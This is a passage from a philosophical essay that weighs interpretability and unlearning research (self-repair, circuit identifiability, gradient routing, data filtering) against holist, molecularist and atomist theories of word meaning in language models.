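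They then proved that a perfect spare can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant part in the intact model, because both have the same activation and gradient and ablating either has no effect. One can find the spare by removing the main parts first and checking whether ablating the candidate now has a larger effect. A ranking based on this comparison placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the same backups, so the response was specific to the heads removed. The method also worked better when they held normalisation fixed, which suggests that these backups are more than a side effect of rescaling.

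Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair was already present in the intact model as opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they changed it by degrees. On their scale, λ = 1 is the signal's normal value, λ = −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution E of many later parts to the right verdict follows a straight line:

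E(λ) = b + γλ.

Suppose that b is −0.5 and γ is −1.5. The part then contributes −2.0 in the intact model, −0.5 at the midpoint and 1.0 when the signal is reversed. The straight line suggests a counterweight whose opposition weakens proportionally as the signal weakens. A spare that switched on only when something was missing would stay at one level until some threshold and then rise. Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate values not used to fit them.

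This corrects the earlier picture of sudden takeover, but the evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts that promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". They also found negative slopes in seven of the ten heads they could test in the names circuit. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' result, because a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, and a head can do this even if it already supports the right name in the intact model.

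The amount of compensation may also depend on a model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the names task. They wrote the loss at the output as

loss = D − R − B − N,

where D is the direct contribution removed, R the relief from heads that had been suppressing the answer, B the net response of the remaining components and N the effect of normalisation. In the table of invented numbers, R is 0, because the part that had been suppressing the answer is an MLP block and not a head. Its 0.6 therefore counts towards B, which is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the loss is 2.0 − 0 − 1.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. When they removed 0.5 logits from the model with 410 million parameters, the response more than made up for it. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as a loss. The larger model still had components that protected the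 answer, but the net response restored much less.

Some behaviours have no obvious backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between words for people and words for things. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", and one like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". Ablating just 20 connections nearly eliminated the circuit's effect on this choice. When they removed the whole circuit and searched what was left, they found no strong replacement, although their search could have missed compensation spread over many weak connections.

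### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even if a network doesn't change, the usual tests may not determine which circuit explains its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They removed different combinations of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that each still gave every answer correctly on its own.

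Méloux and colleagues then asked what the neurons in each circuit compute. An interpretation assigns a logical operation to each neuron, and it passes if the neuron's activations always match that operation. On average, about 536 interpretations passed for each of the 85 circuits. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

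This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that the evidence and the accepted criteria do not single out one explanation. Since 85 circuits can each reproduce the behaviour alone, being able to reproduce it is too weak a test to reveal how the network normally produces it. The result does not show that the intact network has 85 mechanisms, or that one would take over if another failed, as in self-repair.

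The ambiguity could mislead someone who tried to draw a dependence graph from a circuit. One can define "exactly one" as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The definitions are equivalent, but they give the concept different prerequisites. If both interpretations fit the same network, its behaviour and activations do not show which prerequisites belong in the graph.

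In the experiment, the median number of explanations, meaning combinations of circuit and interpretation, rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from these results. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in real models, but think that somebody would have to show why. They also point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network without being the only one. This helps a molecularist less, because she wants to use the circuit to work out which meanings depend on which.

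### Why a zero may hide dependence

An inference may depend on one part of a model even if altering that part leaves the inference unchanged. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports on attention heads that help a model distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, ablating these heads made disambiguation slightly worse on average across layers, but had no systematic effect at the layer that performed best. One explanation is that several heads do overlapping work.

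The number of parts a researcher removes can change the conclusion. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came next. Ablating the five clearest induction heads reduced this ability by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a connected group of 443 heads reduced it by 97.1%, while ablating 443 other heads reduced it by only 2.9%. But the connected group contained over two-fifths of the model's heads, so the experiment does not identify a small mechanism.

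The same could happen in a table of effects between concepts. Suppose that altering "price" changes 2% of a model's test inferences for "sell", and altering "money" also changes 2%, but altering both changes 30%. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.26, and a table that lists only single alterations would not show it. Testing every pair among 10,000 concepts would require about 50 million alterations. An approach based on Gong and colleagues' method could start with far fewer, by altering "price" first and then each of the other 9,999 concepts in turn. It would still not detect cases in which three or more concepts can replace one another.

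Replacing a representation instead of deleting it would not avoid the problem. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in the signal from a statement with the opposite answer, and the counterweights responded to that too. If their response is linear, it is twice as large for a full reversal as for a move to the midpoint.

The graded local holist needs the effects outside a cluster to be really small, so these errors matter more to her than to her opponent. Compensation can also hide connections inside the cluster, but large effects there would still support her. If compensation is stronger in small models, a pattern that looks local in a small model may look less local in a large one. Still, hidden connections are only a possibility until someone finds them, and the studies of self-repair, which mostly removed heads, neurons or layers, don't show how often one concept would compensate for another.

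### Different parts, same meaning

Self-repair also creates a difficulty for one argument for global holism. On this argument, a word's meaning depends on the exact state of the machinery that processes it. Every block in a transformer writes to the same residual stream, so a change almost anywhere alters that state at least slightly, and would therefore alter the meaning of every word.

But if inferential role fixes meaning, and a model draws the same inferences after other heads take over from the ablated ones, the meaning is the same although different parts now realise it. A change in what produces a meaning need not change the meaning, so the argument from shared machinery doesn't establish global holism. It also doesn't refute holists who say that meaning depends on all of a speaker's inferences, because their claim is not about the parts that produce those inferences.

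It is harder to show that self-repair preserves meaning. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, which lowers the probability of the right name from about 93% to 91% if we consider only the two names. The model still gave the same answer, but its disposition to do so was slightly weaker. A holist who counts every difference in disposition can say that the meaning changed a little. If several dispositions can produce the same meaning, as on Jackman's view, the difference may not matter.

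A single preserved answer is also only a small part of an inferential role. McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of one token for each prompt, and they leave open whether later layers also replace the other information the ablated layer would have supplied. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that a compressed model can keep roughly the same accuracy while some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. Particular inferences can therefore change even when average accuracy hardly does.

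A circuit can preserve one use of a distinction and lose another, so a single test can miss a large failure. On the original task, each of Punzo and colleagues' circuits reproduced at least 85% of the full model's contrast between words for people and words for things. On a different set of sentences that called for names of people or things, the full GPT-2 model chose correctly 86% of the time, but its circuit did so only 5% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 94% and 17%.

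A researcher who wanted to show that a word had kept its inferential role after self-repair would need to retest it in a broad range of inferences, including some that the original parts had not obviously supported. A molecularist could test only the few inferences she considers constitutive of the word's meaning, provided she had named them in advance. Even a long list of preserved answers would not be enough for a global holist who holds that any difference in role brings a difference in meaning.

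## How far knowledge can be separated

When a model loses the attention head that copies "Mary", other heads can take over, but no part can supply a fact that the model no longer stores anywhere. If a model loses all its knowledge about viruses and the rest of its knowledge survives, then the rest does not depend on what was lost.

Researchers have tried to separate bodies of knowledge in three ways. Some look for a division in a model trained in the usual way, some train a model so that a subject ends up in weights they can delete, and others leave texts on the subject out of the training data. Only the first can reveal a division that nobody created on purpose.

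### Common and rare facts

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a division in OLMo-2 7B by examining the curvature of its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if it rises quickly when one moves the weights that way. A direction that helps the model recite a single passage hardly affects the loss on other texts, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat in that direction. The average loss remains curved in directions the model uses for many texts.

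To estimate the curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activations entering each weight matrix W and the gradients at its output. The activations have characteristic directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and the gradients have characteristic directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. W is then a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. The component for uᵢ and vⱼ has size uᵢᵀWvⱼ and estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

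Suppose, using invented numbers, that the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 3 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first makes up 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three. In the real model, Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three MLP blocks, out of 32. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

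| Kind of test | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions about facts, with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, and it answered 220 instead of 260. The edit also affected some kinds of facts more than others. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations in the test, fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

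The edit therefore divides knowledge roughly by how widely the model uses the weights behind it. Few people think that the name of a country's largest city is part of what the country's name means, so a molecularist can't easily treat the inferences that survive as the constitutive ones. The division is also less clean than it looks in the table. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by checking which edits suppressed recitation. They don't claim to have removed the memorised material completely.

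### Where a fact seems to be stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. The study uses 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and locates each one by causal tracing, a form of patching. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measure how much of the probability comes back.

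They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, such as another city. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Editing worked well even in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, presumably because a change elsewhere can override what the model has stored. So if altering some part of a model changes what it infers about viruses, this doesn't show that the part stored the model's knowledge of viruses.

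Later work supports this caution. According to *LACUNA* (2026), one study found that success in removing knowledge does not depend causally on targeting the weights that localisation methods select. *LACUNA* also points out that the usual tests are circular. If researchers use one attribution method to locate a fact, and then judge a second method by whether it finds the same place, they learn only whether the two methods agree. To avoid this, *LACUNA* proposes choosing which weights will store some information before training the model on it.

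A fact may also have no single location. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes the circuits for factual knowledge as typically spread over many layers. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models often encode the same fact separately for different tasks, and that ablating one encoding harms some uses of the fact but not others. After such an ablation, a model might be unable to complete "Measles comes from a" but still pick "virus" from a list, so whether it has lost the fact depends on the task.

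### Giving a subject its own weights

Instead of searching for a subject's location, researchers can choose one. In ordinary training, the gradient from each text can change nearly every weight in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking part of the gradient, so that a given text changes only chosen weights. Let a be the number that a neuron computes. Later parts of the network receive

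x = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. If a is 2, then x is 2 whether m is 1 or 0, so the mask m does not affect the model's prediction. But when m is 0, the weights that produced a learn nothing through this neuron.

One method makes a subject removable by adding neurons to the network, routing the subject's gradients to those neurons during training, and deleting them afterwards. A little further training on other texts then repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

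Routing what a model learns about a few words to one region can bring related words there too. Cloud and colleagues confined what one model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in 13 of its 20 layers. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this absorption. Once the chosen region has features that help with related texts, the model uses them for those texts too, which reduces the pressure on other regions to learn the same thing. This suggests that training tends to keep related material together. But California and Oregon are related mostly by geography, which a molecularist would count as belief rather than part of the word's meaning.

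In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "vaccine" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by even more, 1.94, on general educational texts.

The model's performance on hazardous biology and on general texts diverged only after 32 steps of further training on general texts. Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model on two of the hazardous texts to see how easily the knowledge would return. After this retraining, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on hazardous biology, but only 0.03 higher on general texts. The probability of the right next token was therefore typically about 17% lower on hazardous biology and 3% lower on general texts. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation made little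 difference. Measuring dependence immediately after the deletion would have suggested that general knowledge needs virology, but the results after further training show that it largely doesn't.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced selective gradient masking, an improved version of the method. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

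| Article | State of the biology weights | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Active | Biology weights only |
| A random 10% of the others | Set to zero | All other weights |
| The remaining 90% | Active | All weights |

The second row trains the model to work without the biology weights. The third allows for articles that contain some biology but aren't labeled as biology. After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the biology weights to zero.

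They compared the result with two other models, one trained without the biology articles and the other without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The masked model predicted biology worse than both. On general subjects such as history, it predicted about as well as an ordinary model would with roughly 5% less training.

Performance fell further in the neighbouring subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the masked model did worse than the model trained on everything but biology, which did worse than an ordinary model. But the masked model did better than the model trained without those subjects as well as biology, so it had apparently learned a good deal from medical articles without learning much of their biology.

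Knowledge can be strongly separated even when some of the training data is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

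### Boundaries that researchers choose

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, separated several subjects in one model. They added small modules to each MLP block, one per subject, and wrote the block's output as

h_out = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where h is the input, E₁ is the shared core and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. A text on nuclear physics always changes the nuclear physics module, and it also changes the shared weights with a probability that the researchers set. A higher probability improves the model's grasp of the subject but makes the subject harder to remove.

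One model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off gave much the same result as training a model without that subject's texts. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a subject reduced knowledge of it more in larger models, while the effect on everything else stayed small.

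This is impressive engineering, but it shows little about how knowledge would divide without the intervention. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues used children's stories sorted into 48 topics and chose the first four alphabetically for removal. The method separated these too, including "A Deadline or Time Limit", which is not plausibly a natural unit of knowledge.

The same experiment shows how much knowledge a topic can share with other topics. With the deadline module switched off, the model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. For a model that never saw such stories, the figure was 65%. Most of what a model needs to predict these stories, such as English grammar and what people generally do, evidently comes from other text.

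We can learn even less about a model's existing knowledge from the largest experiments so far. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it routed what they learned into small additions and kept the original weights fixed. Separation can also be partial. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied how entangled the knowledge was in the model while keeping the data and removal methods the same. With each of three methods, less entangled models had a better trade-off between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest.

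### Knowledge that a model never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed texts related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. They tested the models on harmless questions that experts use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, measured by questions on 53 other subjects and tests of common sense and reading.

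A filtered model resembles the child in Dummett's argument from learning, who masters one part of a language before another. If the model fully understands the words it uses for history or cookery, understanding those words cannot require knowing virology. The studies do not show whether virology depends on the rest of the language, because nobody trained a model on virology alone, and Roland and colleagues never switched off the shared core. Virology may well depend on a great deal of ordinary English. Such one-way dependence would fit Dummett's ordering better than local holism.

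If any method removes a model's knowledge of one subject and leaves its knowledge of another intact, a model can have the second without the first. Damage to the second subject is much weaker evidence that it depends on the first, because a gentler method might have avoided the damage. Rinberg and colleagues found that the damage from removing knowledge varies greatly with the method. A filtered model shows only that the separation is possible. An ordinary model may still rely on its knowledge of biology when it answers questions about medicine.

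Shilov and colleagues' filtered models give some idea of how much dependence remains. Leaving out only the biology articles made a model worse at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it spent more of its training on other subjects. This may be because medicine draws on biology, or because medical articles contain sentences about biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses the second problem by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It tries to remove medicine while preserving biology, though someone still has to decide which tokens are medical.

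### A model that has forgotten viruses

A hypothetical model has lost most facts about viruses, including which diseases they cause, how they reproduce and how they differ from bacteria. But it still infers "X is not a mineral" from "X is a virus". The model may have lost beliefs, part of the meaning of "virus", or both.

The test requires that the model has lost the facts about viruses. Wrong answers alone don't show this, because knowledge that developers suppress after training can often be recovered. The surviving inference from "X is a virus" to "X is not a mineral" may also have little to do with the word "virus". If the model draws the same conclusion from "X is a blicket", it may just deny by default that anything is a mineral. A better test would use inferences that distinguish viruses from bacteria and poisons. A model that draws the same inferences from all three words has kept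 at most a vague idea of something that makes people ill.

No published experiment quite matches the example. Cloud and colleagues deleted neurons to which they had routed the word "virus", but measured only how well the model predicted text. The nearest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well on these questions, which suggests that they had not learned the facts but understood the words well enough to use the facts when given them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes find the right choice by matching the choice's wording to the passage.

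Dummett would probably ask which uses of "virus" the model has kept. A sentence like "Ann has a virus, so don't share her cup" requires very little biology. If the model still handles such sentences, it has kept the everyday meaning and lost beliefs about viruses. If it has kept only the inference to "not a mineral", it has one consequence of calling something a virus and none of the grounds for doing so, which is hardly enough for understanding. Biologists use the word as part of a theory about unobservable things. If such a theory functions as a unit, as Dummett allows, a model that lost most of it would lose part of the word's meaning as well as beliefs, though he would not expect the loss to affect the meaning of "squirrel".

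Devitt's answer would depend on whether "virus" has any constitutive inferences. If the word refers to viruses through causal relations to them, and if a model can have those relations through what people have written, the model may have lost only beliefs. It could even lose the inference to "not a mineral" and still refer to viruses. If the word's meaning also includes a few inferences, he would have to find out which ones make it useful to ascribe beliefs about viruses, and check whether the model still draws them.

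On this causal account, what a model's words refer to depends partly on its history. Suppose one model learned about viruses and then had that knowledge deleted, while another was trained on the word only in stories about computer viruses. The two might now draw exactly the same inferences. Devitt could say that the first model's word "virus" still refers to the viruses that infect living things and that the second model's never did. Someone who identifies meaning with inferential role would have to say that both models mean the same thing by the word.

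A global holist would say that the model has lost both, because each lost inference helped to fix what "virus" meant. On the strictest version of her view, "measles", "vaccine" and even "mineral" have changed their meanings too, so the model has replaced its old inference with a new one in the same words. But if she allows different sets of inferences to produce the same meaning, she can agree that "mineral" has kept its meaning, and perhaps that "virus" has too.

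## Whether the evidence supports graded local holism

What a model has lost when it forgets viruses depends on what fixes the meaning of "virus". So anyone who wants to use the structure of language models as evidence for graded local holism has to start with a theory of meaning. The argument would go like this:

1. Inferential role fixes what the words of a language model mean.
2. If altering one word's representation changes the inferences the model draws with another word, the size of the change shows how far the second word's meaning depends on the first's.
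3. These effects are large in both directions within small clusters of words, and small from outside a cluster, even when combined.
4. So graded local holism is true of the model's words.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have defended all of it in print. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* addresses the closely related question of whether the features that researchers find in models undermine holism about meaning. It concludes that they do not, provided that the features are countable.

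Steps 1 and 2 together serve as the bridging premise. Step 3 is empirical, and nobody has tested it directly on a language model. The closest experiment erased concepts from an image generator, while most studies of language models measured effects between tasks or whole subjects. The existing evidence therefore doesn't establish graded local holism, even if one accepts the theory of meaning.

The conclusion also applies only to models. One could extend it to English by taking the bold approach that *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* describes but does not adopt, which treats the success of language models as good reason to think that they capture meaning in roughly the right way. On a weaker approach, the models only show what a certain picture of meaning would look like if it were true. The bold approach is risky here because two systems can use words equally well but be organised quite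 differently inside, just as a child and a pocket calculator can get the same sums right in different ways.

### Where a circuit ends

Fodor and Lepore asked molecularists for a principled distinction between the inferences that fix meaning and the rest. Researchers who look for clusters in a model face much the same demand, because they choose the cut-off that determines what belongs to a circuit. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, while Li and Subramani started with the top 10% of units for each example. A neuron just below either cut-off probably matters almost as much as one just above it. A critic can therefore say that the researchers created the boundary, and that they should count every neuron or none.

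How much this matters depends on how quickly the effects fall off. Suppose the meaning of "sell" depends to some degree on 10,000 other words, ranked by the size of their effects. The table compares three invented distributions and assumes for simplicity that effects add up. With the shallow slope, the tenth word has a tenth of the top word's effect and the hundredth word has a hundredth. With the steep slope, the fractions are a hundredth and a ten-thousandth. In the last row, ten words have equally large effects, and each of the other 9,990 has a ten-thousandth of that effect. Each entry gives the share of the total effect that comes from the words above the cut-off.

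| Distribution | Top 0.1% (10 words) | Top 1% (100 words) | Top 10% (1,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow slope | 30% | 53% | 76% |
| Steep slope | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Gap after the tenth word | 91% | 91% | 92% |

A defender of graded local holism might reply that the pattern is stable across cut-offs. Geographers get slightly different maps of British cities depending on the population density they require, but Glasgow and Birmingham appear on all of them, so the differences don't show that there are no cities. This reply works only if the same words fall into the same clusters across a range of cut-offs fixed in advance, and with more than one way of estimating the effects.

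The results for tasks are mixed. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons when Han and colleagues used wider cut-offs, but the difference shrank a lot. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods disagreed about most of the components in a task's circuit. With the shallow slope in the table, even whether the main claim is true depends on the cut-off. The ten closest words together matter less than all the others combined, but the hundred closest matter slightly more.

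Another reply is that the effects may have a natural gap, as in the last row. The data would then have to show many large effects, many tiny ones and hardly any in between, and the gap must not be a product of the method. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* discusses the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes himself as growing grim about the mouth. In a very small language model, the active features included one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing" and one that seems to respond to verbs involving parts of the body. Only four features contributed enough to show up at two decimal places, and the weakest of them reached 8% of its maximum.

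The apparent gap between the features that matter and those that don't may come from the sparse autoencoder used to find them. Its training penalises each additional active feature, so it would tend to remove weak contributions whatever the network was doing. The example is also unusually tidy, since it was chosen for the paper because so few features were active.

A gap would be more convincing if the model itself imposed it. Because features share dimensions, activating one slightly activates others, and the paper suggests that a model may treat activity below some level as noise. Researchers could test this by raising a feature's activity gradually from zero. If later parts of the model responded only above a threshold, weaker activity would have no effect, which would be a difference in kind of the sort Fodor and Lepore wanted. The little evidence there is suggests no such threshold,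 since Ahmad and colleagues found that many later parts respond in proportion to a change in a signal. But they studied a few strong signals, and weak ones may behave differently.

The graded local holist's best reply is that she doesn't need a cut-off, because if dependence comes in degrees, the cluster of "sell" need not have a last member. Dependence falls off steeply but without a gap, and nearly all of it comes from a handful of words wherever one draws the line. Fodor and Lepore's challenge has little force against this view, because the view does not sort inferences into those that count and those that don't.

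She still has to compare the inside of a cluster with the outside, which requires at least a rough boundary. The data would have to show a slope steep enough that any reasonable boundary would give the same result. Circuits can't show this, because researchers find them by discarding the weak effects. With the shallow slope, the words below the top thousand contribute 24% of the total, although each has less than a thousandth of the top word's effect. She could avoid the comparison by giving up clusters and claiming only that some words matter much more than others, but a global holist could agree with that.

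### Features as detectors

An atomist can accept step 3 and reject step 1 by treating a feature as a detector, whose content comes from what it responds to. On this view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet stands for the bridge because pictures and descriptions of the bridge activate it. The inferences the model goes on to draw don't determine the feature's content. So if altering "buy" changes the inferences the model draws with "sell", this shows only how the model uses the two concepts.

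Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two conditions that philosophers commonly place on representations. A state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. The detector view relies on the first condition, which has trouble explaining error. If flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do, the state carries information about flies or bees. It then seems to represent "fly or bee", so the frog makes no error when a bee causes it. Most theories therefore appeal to what the state has the function of detecting or doing. In a language model, training could supply that function, as natural selection does in the frog.

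Millière and Buckner illustrate how one might test both whether a model uses a representation and whether that representation can be wrong. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. A researcher could check whether the model's activations encode the subject as plural, change them to encode it as singular, and see whether the model then produces the right verb. If it does, the model probably misrepresented the subject.

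But once use helps to fix content, it is hard to exclude inference, because inferring is one way of using a representation. An atomist who wants to count only some uses has to say which ones, much as a molecularist has to say which inferences count. A model trained only on text also detects words more directly than things. Millière and Buckner accept that next-token training does not obviously give a model's states the function of representing anything outside language, though one proposal is that later training on human preferences can.

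One advantage of the atomist's account is that it can explain clusters of words without mutual dependence. Suppose the meaning of "king" consists of features such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader", and that "queen" shares "royal" and "leader". If a researcher alters "king" by changing the "royal" feature throughout the model, she will also alter "queen", and vice versa. Step 2 would count this as mutual dependence, although the words depend on "royal" and not on each other. To separate the two explanations, she would have to change only the features that distinguish "king" from "queen".

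*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* gives several reasons to doubt that features are the parts of word meanings. Features add up to a model's activations, but that doesn't show that they are semantic parts. Someone could cut printed English words into strips and rebuild many words from the same strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Many features also seem too specific to be basic ingredients of meaning. A random sample from a small Gemma model included features for roofing materials, sports injuries and the credentials of pilots.

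Fodor raised an older problem about "red". If its meaning is "coloured" plus something else, that extra part must pick out red things without already implying that they are coloured, and it is hard to see what it could be. Degrees make the problem harder. A model can represent "king" with the "royal" feature at half strength, but it is unclear what a word with that meaning would apply to. Anyone who treats degrees of activity inside a model as degrees of meaning faces the same difficulty. A graded local holist can avoid it by measuring how much a meaning changes instead of how much of an ingredient it contains.

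Beckmann and Queloz are concerned with whether language models understand anything, but their account suggests a way to separate meaning from belief. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

- At the conceptual level, a model forms a feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing.
- To understand the state of the world, it must also learn contingent connections between features, such as the connection between Michael Jordan and basketball.
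- Principled understanding comes when a circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts, as when a model stops memorising examples and starts to solve new ones.

A molecularist cannot separate meaning from belief by assigning meaning to a model's features and belief to the connections between them, because contingent facts help to form the features. For example, Beckmann and Queloz expect the bridge feature to unite several descriptions, including "San Francisco's most famous landmark". A person could know which bridge the name refers to and still think that Alcatraz is more famous. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that models can use several mechanisms in parallel, which makes their understanding very different from ours.

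### Weak effects everywhere

A global holist is more interested in the effects that circuits leave out, including the slight effect that changing any block has on later blocks through the residual stream. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, complains that even the most detailed circuits leave much of a model's computation unexplained, including the role of the residual stream and the way local mechanisms combine. He compares a catalogue of circuits to a list of an engine's parts, which does not explain how the engine works.

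This is a fair criticism of the evidence for locality. If many small effects add up to a large one, they will be in the part of the computation that the circuits omit. But an unexplained effect on the residual stream is an effect on meaning only if it also changes inferences.

Some holist descriptions of language models concern how a word's meaning depends on the surrounding text, not on the rest of the language. *Noosemia* (2025) defines "LLM Semantic Holism" as the property by which a token's meaning depends on its relations to all the other tokens in the context window, the text the model is processing. In "Ann put sugar in her tea", the meaning of "sugar" depends on its relations to the other five words, but not on any relation to "squirrel". A molecularist can accept this, since everyone agrees that the surrounding words help determine what "bank" means in a given sentence.

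Grindrod, Porter and Hansen have better evidence for a holism that covers the vocabulary. They treat a word's meaning as set by the words closest to it in a model, not by its exact position. They built one model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), representing each word by the words that occur near it. They then added an Ernest Hemingway short story of fewer than 1,500 words and rebuilt the model.

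The word "glass" changed a great deal. Its closest neighbours changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter", because the story is set in a café. For "know", every similarity score in the list changed slightly, but the nine closest words and their order stayed the same. Adding the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with 21 million words, to 143 million words from Wikipedia had similar results. The neighbours of "atomism" changed noticeably, while those of "can" hardly changed.

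These models are holistic, because every word's position depends on its relations to the others, yet most small additions barely move common words. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen connect this with the philosopher Mary Hesse's view that each new use of a word shifts the meaning of every other word, however slightly. Richard Rorty compared the opposing view to physicists ignoring the gravitational effects of tiny, distant particles. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen suggest that, with language models, we may not need to ignore such small effects on meaning. They also allow that communication can succeed by degrees. If I tell you I like peas and you serve marrowfat peas, which I dislike, a small difference between our meanings has become large enough to notice.

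A big change to "glass" had little effect on "know", which a graded local holist could cite as support. But Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway only three times, so its stability may be due to its frequency rather than its distance from "glass". A test for clusters would compare two equally common words, one closely related to "glass" and the other not, and see which moved further. The lists of neighbours also have a cut-off, so a word might keep its ten nearest neighbours but lose many of its nearest hundred.

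Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, arrives at a form of holism from Dummett's idea that a word gets its meaning from a limited range of sentences. He finds this idea remarkably close to the way language models learn words from their contexts. But he thinks holism then enters "by the back door", because to understand those sentences, one must understand the other words in them, each of which has its own range of sentences, and so on until the whole language is connected.

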